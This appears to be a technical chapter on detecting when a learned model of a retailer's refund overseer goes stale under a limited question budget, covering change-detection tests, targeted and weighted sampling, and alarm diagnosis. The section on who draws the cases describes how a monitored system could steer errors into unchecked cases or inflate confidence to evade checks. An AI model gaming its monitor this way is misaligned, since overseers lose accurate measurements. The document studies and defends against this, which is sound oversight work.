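Suppose the head of customer service can answer at most 100 questions a day. The system picks one request at random from every ten, which gives it 100 chances a day to ask her. If she changes her standards every 200 days on average, ρ is 1 in 20,000. With a lower threshold of 1%, the system starts with a zero probability that her standards have changed and asks nothing for two days. When the probability reaches 1%, it asks. If her answer agrees with the prediction, the probability falls to about 0.92% and the system skips the next 17 chances. If her answer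 disagrees, the probability rises to about 2%, and it takes eight agreements in a row to bring it back below 1%.

Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated the rule on measurements with a bell-shaped distribution whose mean rose by one standard deviation. With the probability of a false alarm fixed at 1 in 10,000, the rule could skip up to 25% of the observations before the change with about the same delay as the full Shiryaev test, or up to 70% if the delay was allowed to grow by 10%. Their later review made a more cautious claim, that for bell-shaped measurements and moderate false-alarm probabilities, the rule uses less than half the observations and keeps the delay within 10% of the full test's.

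The two-threshold rule did much better than skipping at random in simulations that used half the observations before the change. A random rule that skips half the observations collects evidence half as fast both before and after the change, whereas the two-threshold rule skips few observations once the evidence starts to build. Its advantage shrinks if changes are very frequent, because the assumed chance of a change then raises the probability that one has happened almost as fast as the evidence does.

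In one set of simulations, where the change came after 20 steps on average, the rule used only 7.5% of the observations before the change. Its average delay was 30 steps, compared with about 13 by the standard formula for the full test. In theory, the difference becomes negligible as false alarms become rarer, but here the formula came within about 10% of the delay only when the false-alarm probability fell to about 10⁻²².

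### Sleeping without a guess about the date

Shiryaev's approach needs an estimate of how often the overseer changes, and here the estimate also decides how long the system goes without asking. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, removed it by adapting CUSUM. Instead of resetting negative evidence to zero, their test, DE-CuSum, uses the shortfall to decide how long to sleep:

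1. While the evidence is at zero or above, ask at every chance and add the log-likelihood ratio of each answer.
2. If the evidence falls below zero, stop asking and add a small constant μ at each skipped chance.
3. When the evidence gets back to zero, start asking again.
4. Raise the alarm when the evidence reaches the upper threshold.

With a smaller μ, the system skips more chances before it asks again. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) gives a simple approximation for choosing μ. If the system is to use a share β of its chances while nothing has changed, μ should be about β/(1 − β) times the average evidence that an answer subtracts during that time. In the refund example an answer subtracts 0.0282 nats on average, so using a fifth of the chances requires a μ of about 0.0071. An agreement takes the evidence from zero to −0.091,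 and the system then skips 13 chances. On a day without disagreements, it asks only seven or eight questions.

The upper threshold controls false alarms, and μ controls the number of questions. Sleeping cannot add false alarms at a given threshold. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) explains that the evidence in DE-CuSum never exceeds the evidence in an ordinary CUSUM that sees every observation, so DE-CuSum never crosses the threshold before the ordinary test does.

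We calculated the worst-case delay for a rise to 16%, with at most 100 questions a day and one false alarm every 500 days:

| Rule | Average answers a day while the model is sound | Days to detect | Extra mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at every chance | 100 | 1.8 | 150 |
| Sleep | 50 | 2.0 | 160 |
| Skip at random | 50 | 3.2 | 260 |
| Sleep | 20 | 2.9 | 230 |
| Skip at random | 20 | 6.8 | 540 |

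Sleeping through half the chances adds about 9% to the delay, much as in the simulations with bell-shaped measurements. The results could have differed, because each of those measurements carried 0.5 nats, about 14 times as much as one of her answers. Sleeping through four fifths of the chances adds about 60%, but the alarm still comes four days earlier than with random skipping. In both cases, the test needs about as many answers as an ordinary CUSUM with the same threshold, but it collects them faster after the change. With an average of 20 a day, it needs about 136 answers and sleeps for about half of the 2.9-day delay, mostly after early agreements that happened by chance.

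If the size of the change is unknown, Hou and colleagues design the test for the possible change that is hardest to detect. For example, if any rise to 12% or more would matter, they would design it for 12%. On public health data, the test detected the start of a pandemic almost as quickly as a version that skipped no observations. Their proof that the design is optimal assumes continuous likelihood ratios, which yes-or-no answers do not have, so the design is sensible for refunds but not guaranteed to be optimal.

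### The cost of waiting for the next answer

*Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) states that a test can drop any fixed fraction of the observations before a change "without any loss in the asymptotic performance". Asking questions rarely can still delay detection in practice, because the result describes a limit in which the fraction stays fixed while false alarms become ever rarer. In that limit, the detection delay grows without bound, so a fixed wait for the next question becomes a negligible part of it.

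Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, examines what happens when questions become rarer too. Let b be the share of cases that the system asks about while the model is sound, h the information per answer, and A the scale of false-alarm control, meaning that the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. Cao proves that any rule that decides when to ask from its own past answers has a worst-case delay, counted in cases, of at least about

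1/b + ln A / h.

The first term is the wait for the next question, and the second is the time needed to collect evidence, even if the system asks about every case from then on.

The wait comes from the gaps between questions. If the system asks for an answer on 1% of cases, the gaps average about 100 cases, however the questions are spaced. The wait is longest when a change comes just after a question, because the system gets no new answers until the next one and so has no reason to ask sooner. If the questions are evenly spaced and the change comes at a random moment, the wait is only half a gap on average, but Lorden's measure of delay uses the worst case. Evidence only begins to accumulate with the next answer, so the time needed to gather enough of it adds to the wait.

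The proof needs the limit on early false alarms. Cao shows that a limit on the average run length alone would allow a rule that almost always starts with a false alarm. Before starting, the rule tosses a biased coin. With probability 1 − b, it raises an alarm at the first case. With probability b, it asks about every case and uses a very high threshold. Its average number of questions and its average run length are both acceptable, and if it gets past the first case, it never has to wait for a question.

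For the refund system, 20 questions a day is 2% of cases, so the wait is about 50 cases. If A is 500,000 cases, or 500 days, gathering the evidence takes about 380 more cases, so the wait is a small part of the total. The two would be equal at about 2.6 questions a day, and at one question a week the wait would be 7,000 cases. For the agents described earlier whose questions become ever rarer, the wait grows without limit.

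These are only the leading terms, and the corrections are large at this scale. In one version of the theorem, a single correction would subtract more than 200 cases in the refund example. It is also unknown whether any rule that relies on past answers can achieve the bound. Cao used language models to help develop the proofs and reports verifying every step.

### When the cases change too

The system sees every refund request, including those it doesn't ask her about. If the requests change when her standards do, the system can notice and start asking her questions before the next planned one. Suppose a fashion for wearing clothes once and returning them raises the share of requests about opened goods from 20% to 35%, and she becomes stricter in response. In a block of 200 requests, chance usually moves that share by about three points, so a rise of 15 points would stand out within about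 five hours.

Cao's rule cuts the stream of cases into blocks, averages the inputs in each block and compares the result with a threshold that ordinary blocks rarely exceed. After an unusual block, it asks about every case in the next block. The inputs affect only when the rule asks, and the alarm depends entirely on the answers, since unusual requests may still be easy to predict. In a simplified model where a harmful change always shifts the inputs by the same amount, this rule removes the wait to first order, leaving only the time needed to collect evidence.

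When the overseer's standards change but the requests do not, studying the requests more closely cannot help. Cao proves that the same lower bound then applies to every rule, including those that use the requests. This is the hard case for an overseer model, but the retailer can make it rarer by recording other signs of a change of mind, such as a memo in which she tells her staff to be tougher on opened goods.

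Cao tested the rules on US census survey data, using models trained on Californians and applied to people in other states. On one task, predicting travel time, the error rate rose from 31% to 44% when the people came from Nebraska. In a second scenario, Cao kept the Californian inputs and flipped some outcomes at random, which raised the error rate to 39%. This is closer to a change in the overseer's standards alone. These were the average delays, in cases, when each rule other than the last could ask about 1% of cases before the change. Cao stopped each of the 500 runs after 200,000 cases, so the largest figures understate the true delays.

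| Rule | Nebraska (inputs change) | Flipped outcomes (inputs unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at random | 77,356 | 185,319 |
| Ask according to past answers | 5,623 | 11,052 |
| Ask when inputs change | 838 | 191,466 |
| Use both signals | 841 | 18,634 |
| Ask about every case | 803 | 2,700 |

The input trigger was almost as fast as asking about every case when the inputs changed, but it missed the change in 411 of the 500 runs where the inputs stayed the same. The combined rule, which splits its questions between the two signals, was almost as fast as the input trigger in Nebraska. It was much more reliable than the input trigger on the flipped outcomes, although slower there than the rule that used only past answers. A retailer worried mainly about changes in the overseer's own views should therefore allocate most of its questions to the past-answer signal.

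The input trigger's other weakness is that it also reacts to harmless changes. In a similar test on predicting income, the inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California's by comparable amounts. The error rate rose from 17% to 28% in South Dakota but fell to 15% in DC. The trigger did not distinguish between the two, and it generated questions about more than 99.7% of the DC cases. Cao's limit on questions applies only while the inputs look normal. If the retailer started selling garden furniture, the same trigger could send the head of customer service nearly 1,000 questions a day for months. A variant that adjusts to the new inputs once the answers look sound generated far fewer questions in DC, but Cao tried it on only one of the two tasks.

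A pacing rule can prevent such a flood. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) uses one for image classifiers that keep adapting after deployment and occasionally request a label. The system scores each batch of images by its number of confident predictions, and requests a label if the score is high compared with recent batches. If it has used more labels so far than its target, it becomes more selective. The system is meant to improve the model, not to detect a change, so the retailer should copy the pacing but not the preference for confident predictions.

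### A surge that a person can answer

Cao's bound does not limit how many questions can be asked after a change. For the refund system, the leading terms add up to about 430 cases, or ten hours, and detecting the change that quickly would require her to answer about 380 questions in those ten hours. If she can answer at most 100 a day, we can apply the formula to the 100 daily chances to ask instead of the 1,000 cases. With an average of 20 questions a day before the change, the wait is five chances and gathering the evidence takes 314, for a total of 3.2 days. We calculated that sleeping would take only 2.9 days. A lower bound cannot exceed an achievable delay, so the corrections left out of the formula clearly matter here.

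The 2.9-day figure holds only if she answers each question before the system decides whether to ask the next, and only if her answers are independent. A surge also makes the test much more sensitive to a bad day. In the earlier example, she has one bad day in 20, and answering 20 questions on that day adds about 2.9 nats to the evidence. If the system reacts to the first few disagreements by asking more, it collects dozens of further answers from the same bad day. About 40 would be enough for an alarm, so the retailer could face a false alarm every few weeks.

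It is safer to wait until the next day before asking more questions, because the day after a bad day is usually an ordinary one, when she disagrees with only 6.8% of predictions in this example. Suppose the system normally asks 15 questions a day, but asks 100 on the day after the evidence ends at 2 or more. At the ordinary rate of disagreement, 100 answers lower the evidence by about 3.8 nats on average, which is usually enough to clear the model. While the model is sound and her answers are independent, we estimate that the system asks 100 questions on about one day in 20, so the average is still about 20 questions a day. A rise in disagreement to 16% takes about four and a half days to detect, with about 350 extra mismatches, compared with 2.9 days when reacting to each answer and 6.8 days when asking 20 questions every day.

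A surge can also let a stale model pass if the head of customer service starts approving cases by reflex, and the falling catch rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that long sessions encourage this. The retailer should add planted cases on surge days and cap requests at the number she can read. Lowering the cap from 100 a day to 50 would delay detection by less than a day, from about 2.9 days to 3.8, under the rule that reacts to each answer.

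## Which cases to ask the overseer about

So far, the refund system has mostly picked the overseer's 20 daily cases at random. She and the model have agreed on most such requests for years, so the retailer might learn more by choosing the cases deliberately. Choosing well can cut the time to detect a local change from weeks to days, but choosing badly can keep the system from ever detecting it.

### Asking only when the model is unsure

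Many prediction models attach a confidence to each prediction. To save a labeller's time, people often ask only about low-confidence cases, since those answers usually improve the model most. This works while the overseer's standards stay the same, but it can hide a change in them.

Suppose the overseer model is less than 90% sure about 200 of the day's 1,000 requests, and the system draws all 20 questions from those. The head of customer service has usually refunded opened cosmetics, which make up 5% of requests, so the model confidently predicts "refund" for them. Then she starts refusing them. The system never asks about these requests, so the answers it gets from her look the same as before, and asking ten times as many questions from the same group would not help. If her rate of disagreement with the predictions in this category rises from 8% to 92%, the change adds 42 mismatches a day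 for as long as the system runs.

The confidence score measures how consistent the overseer's past answers were, so it doesn't indicate whether she would still give them. Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner has the same weakness.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PORTAL, a controller that chooses among several image classifiers for each batch of inputs and requests labels to guide its choice. It stops requesting labels when no other classifier could overtake the current best one within the number of labels it has left. This saves many labels if nothing changes. On one set of real images, PORTAL used about 131 labels when it kept all its past evidence and 391 when it started afresh with each batch, and it was slightly more accurate when it kept the evidence.

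In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues then swapped the probabilities of the two most common classes, 72.5% and 22.5%, halfway through a run of 100 batches. The classifiers' predictions did not change. The results below are averages over five runs and cover the last 50 batches.

| Treatment of old labels | Accuracy with no change | Accuracy after the reversal | Labels bought after the reversal |
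|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 72.2% | 22.5% | 0 |
| Keep all, plus one reserved label per batch | 72.2% | 27.2% | 73 |
| Same, but discard old labels after a surprise | 71.8% | 55.4% | 125 |
| Keep none | 62.6% | 64.1% | 150 |
| Discount by 10% at each reuse | 72.2% | 67.7% | 150 |

The selector that kept all its old labels had so much evidence for its old choice that no feasible number of new labels could overturn it, so it requested none and did not detect the reversal. Reserving one label per batch barely helped, because a fixed tie-breaking rule sent the reserved label to the same group of cases each time and the old labels still outweighed the new ones. Discounting old labels recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the selector then requested labels constantly.

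Zhang and colleagues also tested "guarded" selectors, which reserve labels for periodic checks, request several labels in a row after a surprising one, and try out a switch before committing to it. With at most 120 labels, the guarded selectors' accuracy after an abrupt change was 9.5 points higher than that of a selector that discounted old labels by 5% per batch. The guarded selectors settled on the best choice within ten batches in 92% of runs, and in stable periods they lost only 0.12 points compared with the best fixed choice. The reason for the failure will carry over to an overseer model, but the percentages won't, because they come from simulated data on choosing among classifiers.

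A long record of past answers doesn't slow CUSUM, but it may slow a retrained overseer model. If the model predicts the overseer's most common past answer, and she has approved 1,000 refunds for opened cosmetics, she must refuse more than 1,000 before the prediction changes. At one question a day in that category, this takes nearly three years.

### A separate test for each category

Random questions would reach opened cosmetics, but a pooled test would respond slowly. Her reversal raises the overall disagreement rate only to

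0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 92% = 12.2%.

Each answer then yields about 0.0105 nats of evidence, so the first-order rule gives a delay of about 880 answers, or 44 days. As before, that rule overestimates the delay. We calculate that CUSUM with the usual threshold of 5.4 would take about 390 answers, or 19 days, and that in that time the system would make about 800 extra mismatched decisions.

Suppose the retailer instead divides requests into 20 equally common categories, which statisticians call strata, and asks one question a day in each. Each category has its own CUSUM, designed to detect a rise in the disagreement rate from 8% to 92%. A disagreement adds ln(0.92/0.08), or 2.44 nats, and an agreement subtracts the same amount. The test is therefore equivalent to a score that rises by one for each disagreement and falls by one for each agreement, but never below zero.

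Twenty tests are more likely to raise a false alarm than one, so the retailer raises the threshold from ln 10,000 to ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats, which corresponds to a score of five. After a reversal, the category reaches that score in about six answers on average, or six days.

The correction is stricter than it needs to be, because each test receives only a twentieth of the answers. We calculate that with a threshold of five, the 20 tests together would raise a false alarm about once in 36 years. With a threshold of four, they would raise one about every 1,140 days and detect the reversal in under five days, after about 200 extra mismatches.

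Separate tests are faster because they don't mix informative answers with uninformative ones. An answer about a reversed category carries 2.05 nats. Averaged over all 20 questions, that is about 0.10 nats per answer, ten times what the pooled test gets from the same answers.

Testing a category separately also speeds up detection in the original example. If opened goods of all kinds make up 20% of requests and her new strictness affects only them, the disagreement rate for those requests has to rise from 8% to 48% to bring the overall rate to 16%. A test designed for that rise would need about 13 answers from the category. At four answers a day, it would take about three days, compared with a week for the pooled test.

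These figures assume, among other things, that she reverses completely. If her disagreement rate in a 5% category rises only to 50%, the test with a threshold of four takes about 20 days to detect the change, and if it rises to 30%, about 115 days. A test designed for a rise to 30% would detect that in about a month. As before, the retailer can hedge by splitting its bets between large and small changes.

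Separate tests also work poorly when the change doesn't follow the category boundaries. Suppose she reverses her policy on customers who return things often, and they account for 5% of requests in every product category. Each category's rate rises only to 12.2%, and the 20 tests would take about 200 days to raise an alarm. The retailer should therefore keep the pooled test as well. If it allows the pooled test one false alarm every 1,000 days, the two kinds of test together raise a false alarm about every 530 days. For a general rise to 16%, this stricter limit delays the pooled test's alarm by only about a day.

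Finally, the calculation assumes that a sound model disagrees with her 8% of the time in every category. A category full of borderline requests could have a rate of 20%, and that test alone would then raise a false alarm about every 560 days. Each category therefore needs its own baseline, and measuring 20 baselines takes roughly 20 times as many answers as measuring one to the same precision.

This limits how finely the retailer can divide its requests. With 200 categories of equal size, each would get one question every ten days, and detecting a reversal would take about 46 days. Pooling would be quicker if she reversed on many categories at once, but useless if she reversed on just one, because the overall rate would rise only to 8.4%. The retailer should choose a modest number of categories that match policies she might revise, such as opened goods, late returns or missing receipts. It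 should define them before looking at her answers, since almost any set of answers contains some group with an unusual number of disagreements.

### Signs that she may disagree

Within categories, or where useful categories are hard to define, the retailer can look for requests on which the overseer is likely to disagree with the learned model. One sign is that several models predict different answers. If two models predict the same answer, the retailer cannot learn from the overseer's reply which is better, so it should ask her about requests on which their predictions differ.

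Zhang and colleagues measured how many labels this saves when choosing among four classifiers. With all else equal, picking cases at random took 133 labels, picking those on which the classifiers disagreed took 97, and picking those whose labels were most likely to affect the choice took 86. Accuracy was the same to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Five models trained on the same old answers may all be stale, so comparing them may not reveal a change. It would be more useful to compare a model trained on all the overseer's answers with one trained on only those from the last few months, because a difference between them may point to a change. The recent model still needs fresh answers from the affected category to learn anything new about it.

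Requests near the decision boundary are also worth asking about. If the model gives a request a 55% chance of a refund, a slight tightening of the overseer's standards could change the answer. Such requests are good for detecting a gradual change because it affects them first. They don't help detect when she reverses a rule outright, such as the one for opened cosmetics.

A third method is to ask about cases similar to those the model predicted wrongly. If the overseer disagreed with two predictions about electrical goods last week, a few more questions about electrical goods may show whether something has changed. But many past errors result only from her inconsistency, and this method keeps selecting requests she finds difficult.

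The time since the last question is also useful because it does not depend on any model's estimate of where problems are likely, so it leads the system to ask again about familiar cases as well as doubtful ones.

Choosing cases by any of the first three signs can produce a biased sample, and collecting more answers does not remove the bias. Suppose the retailer is comparing the old model with a retrained one that is five percentage points more accurate overall but three points less accurate on requests near the boundary. It asks only about requests near the boundary, and the models disagree on a quarter of them. Under a formula that Zhang and colleagues give for this situation, the chance of choosing the model that is worse overall grows with the number of answers. We calculate that it is about 73% after 100 answers and 97% after 1,000.

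### An adaptive scheme for local changes

Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, combine past errors with the time since the last question. Their method, PASS, is for models that predict a number, such as a price, when a change may affect only some kinds of input. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick some earlier cases at random, favoring those with large squared errors, and ask about new cases close to them.
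2. Divide the possible inputs into cells and draw a cell at random. Accept it with a probability that grows with the time since the last question there, and otherwise draw again. Ask about a case in the accepted cell, and repeat until the questions run out.
3. Summarize the round's errors, for example by the average of the largest ones, and update a moving average that gives recent rounds more weight.
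4. Raise an alarm if the moving average crosses a limit.

The first step focuses on cases where a change already seems likely, and the second explores more widely. In simulations, Pyeon and colleagues shifted the correct answers in 1% of the input space. Each round had 20 questions, and the limits were set to allow one false alarm every 200 rounds on average. When PASS used half its questions to explore, it detected sudden shifts 39% sooner on average than random sampling did.

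More exploration generally made PASS slower to detect shifts in these tests. For a shift three times the standard deviation of the noise, the average delay was 16–19 rounds when 20% of the questions were used for exploration and 25–29 rounds when 80% were. Pyeon and colleagues recommend using 20% to 50%, toward the higher end if changes may be widespread. For shifts only as large as the noise, detection took 105–120 rounds even with 20% exploration, a weak result given that false alarms come every 200 rounds.

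Another test of PASS used British electricity prices, with a model of the normal market in 2020 and data from the energy crisis of 2022. PASS could sample only 8 of the 48 half-hourly prices each day. It raised alarms around March 9 and in mid-August, much as a chart using all 48 prices did, while random sampling missed the March change. The prices it sampled were clustered around 4–5 p.m., when prices had risen most. This is a single case, and it suits the method well because the change was concentrated in a few hours of the day.

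The exploration step provably keeps PASS from abandoning any cell for good, but a cell can wait a very long time for a question. In one simulation, eight input variables with four intervals each produced 65,536 cells. At ten exploratory questions a day, an unvisited cell would wait about 18 years on average. A change that covers many cells would be detected much sooner, but such long waits are why the retailer should explore a few broad categories instead of many small cells.

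Pyeon and colleagues say that PASS extends naturally to classification, but they tested it only on numerical predictions. With yes-or-no answers, every disagreement has the same squared error, so the system would ask about requests similar to past disagreements, many of which are borderline.

Given the noise floors estimated earlier for borderline and clear-cut requests, even a perfect model of the overseer would disagree with her on 5.7% of random requests and about 12.7% of requests chosen for their resemblance to past disagreements. A test with a limit set for random sampling would mistakenly signal a change from the higher rate. Pyeon and colleagues avoid this by setting their limits from data sampled in the same way as the requests being tested.

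### Learning which category to watch

Choosing where to look while watching for a change resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, study a system that can take only one measurement at a time. Measurements differ in how much they reveal about a given change. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no method can have an average delay much below

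ln(1/α) / D,

up to a constant factor, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm before a set date and D is the information from the most informative measurement. The fastest strategy is to take that measurement every time, but only someone who already knew what had changed could do so.

In the refund example, someone who knew that the overseer had reversed her position on opened cosmetics would ask all 20 questions about them and get 2.05 nats from each. The alarm could then come within a few hours. Spreading the questions evenly over 20 categories yields a twentieth as much evidence.

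The method in the paper, ε-GCD, tries to find the informative measurement as it goes along. With probability ε it takes a measurement at random. Otherwise, it works out which possible change best fits the random measurements so far and takes the measurement that would reveal most about that change. The alarm depends only on the targeted measurements. In simulations, these were the average delays, including those of an ideal method that knew the change in advance:

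| Number of locations | Change known in advance | ε-GCD | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 112 | 306 |
| 15 | 31 | 158 | 460 |
| 20 | 31 | 196 | 616 |
| 25 | 31 | 253 | 764 |

ε-GCD took about a third as long as random sampling but four to eight times as long as the ideal method. A variant that used all its measurements to identify the change was faster, with delays of 98 to 191.

The method needs the random share because it can learn where to look only from random measurements. In the paper's bound on the delay, the time spent learning grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ when the random share ε is small, so halving ε could multiply that time by 16. Gopalan and colleagues say a finer analysis might improve this bound. The theory also requires a known disagreement rate before the change and a finite list of possible changes, such as "she reverses on category 1" or "she reverses on category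 2".

The retailer can use a simpler version with the category scores. Each day, it asks ten questions in rotation across the categories, so every category gets one every two days. It asks the other ten about the category with the highest score at the end of the previous day or, if all scores are zero, the one with the most past disagreements. We estimate that this would detect a reversal in about three days, even if the change came just after a question in that category, compared with nearly five days if the questions were spread evenly.

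Concentrating questions this way does not increase the false-alarm rate per answer, as long as the answers are independent and the system picks requests at random within each category. Each test advances only when the overseer answers a question in its category, so asking more often in one category leaves fewer answers for the others.

Cutting the rotation to two of the 20 daily questions would slow detection of the reversal to about 12 days, because each category could wait up to ten days for a question. With no rotation, the system would never ask about a category that had looked sound in the past. The retailer could reasonably reserve at least half of its questions for the rotation.

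### Weighting the answers

Once the system asks about some cases more often than others, the plain share of disagreements no longer estimates the overall rate. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each answer in inverse proportion to its probability of selection. If π is the probability that the system would ask about a given case, the estimated rate is

(sum of loss/π over the cases asked about) / (total number of cases).

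Suppose the system asks about 5% of the 200 borderline requests each day and 1.25% of the 800 clear-cut ones, which gives ten questions of each kind. A mismatch on a borderline request stands for 1/0.05 = 20 requests, and a mismatch on a clear-cut one stands for 1/0.0125 = 80. Over ten days, she disagrees with 20 of the 100 borderline predictions and 5 of the 100 clear-cut ones. The plain rate is 25/200, or 12.5%, which is high enough for CUSUM to build up evidence against the model. The weighted rate is

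(20 × 20 + 5 × 80) / 10,000 = 8%,

so the model is performing exactly as expected.

The betting test can use the same weights. Compared with random sampling at 2%, a borderline answer counts 2/5 = 0.4 times as much and a clear-cut one counts 2/1.25 = 1.6 times as much. The retailer multiplies each loss by the matching weight before putting it in the usual formula. With λ at 1.087, a disagreement on a clear-cut request multiplies the retailer's wealth by 2.65, one on a borderline request multiplies it by 1.35, and any agreement reduces it by 8.7% as before. If the overall rate is at most 8%, the bets still don't increase the retailer's wealth on average, so the false-alarm limit holds.

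The estimate becomes erratic when the system is very unlikely to ask about some cases. If it asks about only one in 500 confident predictions, a single mismatch stands for 500 requests and raises that day's estimate by 50 points. Setting a minimum probability of asking about each case prevents this. For example, if half of the questions go to cases picked completely at random, no answer can count for more than twice its normal weight. If the system never asks about some cases, no weighting can make up for the missing answers.

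Zhang and colleagues tested Contextual Active Model Selection (CAMS), which uses such weights in a series of decisions. For each image, CAMS chooses a classifier and then decides whether to request the label. The probability of a request depends on how uncertain the outcome looks, and each label is weighted by the inverse of that probability. Their version requested at most about 129 labels, even when it was allowed 655. Its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 59.7% for the best single classifier, partly because it kept picking classifiers at random even when one was clearly best. Correct weights can therefore prevent bias in the evidence without ensuring good decisions.

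The retailer can also ask more often about requests with more money at stake. If the system is ten times as likely to ask about a $500 request as a $50 one, the unweighted share of disagreements among the requests it asks about estimates the share of money affected by mismatches, rather than the share of requests. That may be the better figure for deciding whether to suspend the model, but it is a poor one for protecting customers with small claims, because the system would seldom check their requests.

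### Who draws the cases

Importance weighting works only if the recorded probabilities are the ones the system used. The system must set each probability before it sees the overseer's answer, just as it must set each stake in the betting test beforehand. If someone later edited the log to change the probability for the five clear-cut mismatches from 1.25% to 5%, each would count as 20 requests instead of 80, and the estimated rate would fall from 8% to 5% without any change in her answers.

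The probability of asking the overseer about a case may depend on the request, the model's prediction and her earlier answers. For example, a rule may increase that probability after last week's disagreements, but it may not drop a question because her answer to it looks odd.

As in an election audit, the monitored system must also be unable to influence which cases are drawn. Otherwise, errors could collect in the cases that nobody checks, even without any intention to deceive. If training rewards low measured disagreement, it can favor any behavior that lowers the measurement. For example, if the overseer is rarely asked about high-confidence predictions, training can favor giving wrong predictions high confidence scores. Correct weights would compensate on average, but the estimate would be erratic because few mismatches would be found.

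The retailer can guard against this by fixing the order of steps. The system first records the request, its prediction and any confidence score. A separate program then calculates the probability of asking, using a published rule that sets a minimum probability for every request, and draws a random number to decide whether to ask. The overseer model has no access to that program or its random numbers, and the log includes every draw, even those that did not lead to a question.

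### When targeting gains little

Targeting helps to find a local change or to choose between two models. It helps much less with estimating the overall disagreement rate, which is an average over all requests. With 200 random questions and a true rate of 8%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.92 percentage points. The design above, which asks half its questions about borderline requests, gives the same standard deviation. The extra questions about borderline requests make that part of the estimate more precise, but leave fewer for the 80% of requests that are clear-cut.

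The best split in this example gives 31% of the questions to borderline requests and reduces the standard deviation to 1.80 points, which is equivalent to saving about 12% of the questions. The saving would be much greater if mismatches never occurred on clear-cut requests, but then the best split would give those requests no questions, and the retailer would have the original problem again.

A comparison by Zhang and colleagues is also discouraging for targeted checks. They simulated inputs from 300 hidden groups, each with a small share of atypical cases. In one version, the periodic checks favored atypical cases and used weights to correct for it. In the other, the checks were uniform. After an abrupt change, the guarded selector's lead over a selector that discounted old labels was 3.9 points with targeted checks and 4.8 points with uniform ones. With repeated changes, the leads were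 3.3 and 3.8 points. The margins of error are wide, and each figure compares two selectors, not the two ways of checking directly, but there is no sign that favoring atypical cases made the guarded selector more useful.

For the overall rate, then, the retailer may as well use half of its questions on a fixed share of requests, chosen at random. It can use the other half on whichever category looks most suspicious, and count those answers in that category's own test.

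### Using predictions for the cases she doesn't see

On a typical day, 980 requests never reach the head of customer service. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* offers a way to use such cases. A second model predicts the missing answers, and the test corrects these predictions with the real answers. Applied to refunds, the estimated disagreement rate is

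The estimate is the rate against the second model's answers on the unseen requests, plus a correction from the requests the overseer sees. The correction is the rate against her real answers minus the rate against the second model's answers, both measured on the requests she sees.

If the second model tends to make the overseer model look too good, the difference in the second pair of brackets corrects for this on average. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds however bad the second model is. The test can also rely less on the second model if that model's predictions prove uninformative, as long as the adjustment is based on earlier data.

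In the paper's experiments, each time step provided one real label and 15 unlabelled cases. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The prediction-powered test raised an alarm around step 500, and a test that used only the real labels raised one around step 530. For an image classifier, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600, and the same two tests raised alarms around steps 760 and 800, respectively. The prediction-powered test's delays were therefore 12–20% shorter, and the improvement was larger with stronger labelling models. A test without any real labels never raised an alarm in the image experiment.

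The gain could be smaller for an overseer whose standards have changed. Suppose the second model was also trained on her old answers, and it disagrees with the overseer model on 5% of requests. After she becomes stricter, that figure stays at 5%, because neither model has been trained on her new answers. Over ten days, she disagrees with 32 of the 200 predictions she sees, or 16%, and the estimate is 5% + (16% − 5%) = 16%. The estimate is right, but all the evidence of the change comes from her 200 answers.

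Her own inconsistency limits the gain further. Most of the 8% disagreement comes from her wavering, which could not be predicted even by a perfect second model that always predicted her usual answer. We calculate that, while the overseer model is sound, this perfect model would give 20 fresh answers the precision of about 29. The retailer could get the same precision by asking her nine more questions a day, so building a second model makes sense only if her time is very expensive or the second model has newer information, such as her latest memo to staff.

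## After an alarm: finding out what changed

An alarm means that the overseer model has been disagreeing with the head of customer service unusually often. This has five likely explanations. The extra disagreements may be due to chance. She may have had a few bad days. The requests may have become harder to predict. Someone may have altered the model or the software that supplies its inputs. Or she may have adopted new standards, which is the only case in which the model is stale.

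The right response depends on the reason. If she was ill for a week and the retailer retrains the model on that week's answers, the model learns her mistakes. If a software update broke the model, the retailer should undo the update before asking her for anything. Four checks help to separate the reasons:

| Reason | New random sample | Stored cases put through the model again | Old cases put to her again | Mix of requests |
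|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Back to about 8% | Same predictions | Usual number of reversals | Same |
| Passing lapse | Back to about 8% once it ends | Same predictions | Usual number once it ends | Same |
| Different cases | Still high | Same predictions | Usual number | Changed |
| Changed model | Still high | Different predictions | Usual number | Same |
| New standards | Still high | Same predictions | Many, mostly in one direction | Same |

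The second and fourth checks take none of her time, so the retailer can run them on the day of the alarm. Chance and a passing lapse look alike in the table, but disagreements from a lapse usually fall on one or two days. The retailer can show her those cases again a week later. If she goes back to her usual answers, it was a lapse, and some of her refund decisions from those days may need correcting.

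### Why the alarm needs new answers

Re-examining the answers that triggered the alarm will not show whether the alarm is real. CUSUM resets its evidence to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 5.4. Any sequence of answers that takes the evidence from zero to just past that threshold is about 220 times as probable at a disagreement rate of 16% as at 8%. Because this ratio is nearly the same for every such sequence, the final climb from zero looks almost the same in a false alarm as it does after a real rise to 16%. We estimate that in both cases it lasts about 100 answers and contains about 19 disagreements.

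The rate estimated from those answers is therefore 19%, when the true rate is either 16% or 8%. If the rate had risen to 12%, the estimate would be about 16%. The test stops when the evidence of a change is high, so the answers just before an alarm overstate the change on average.

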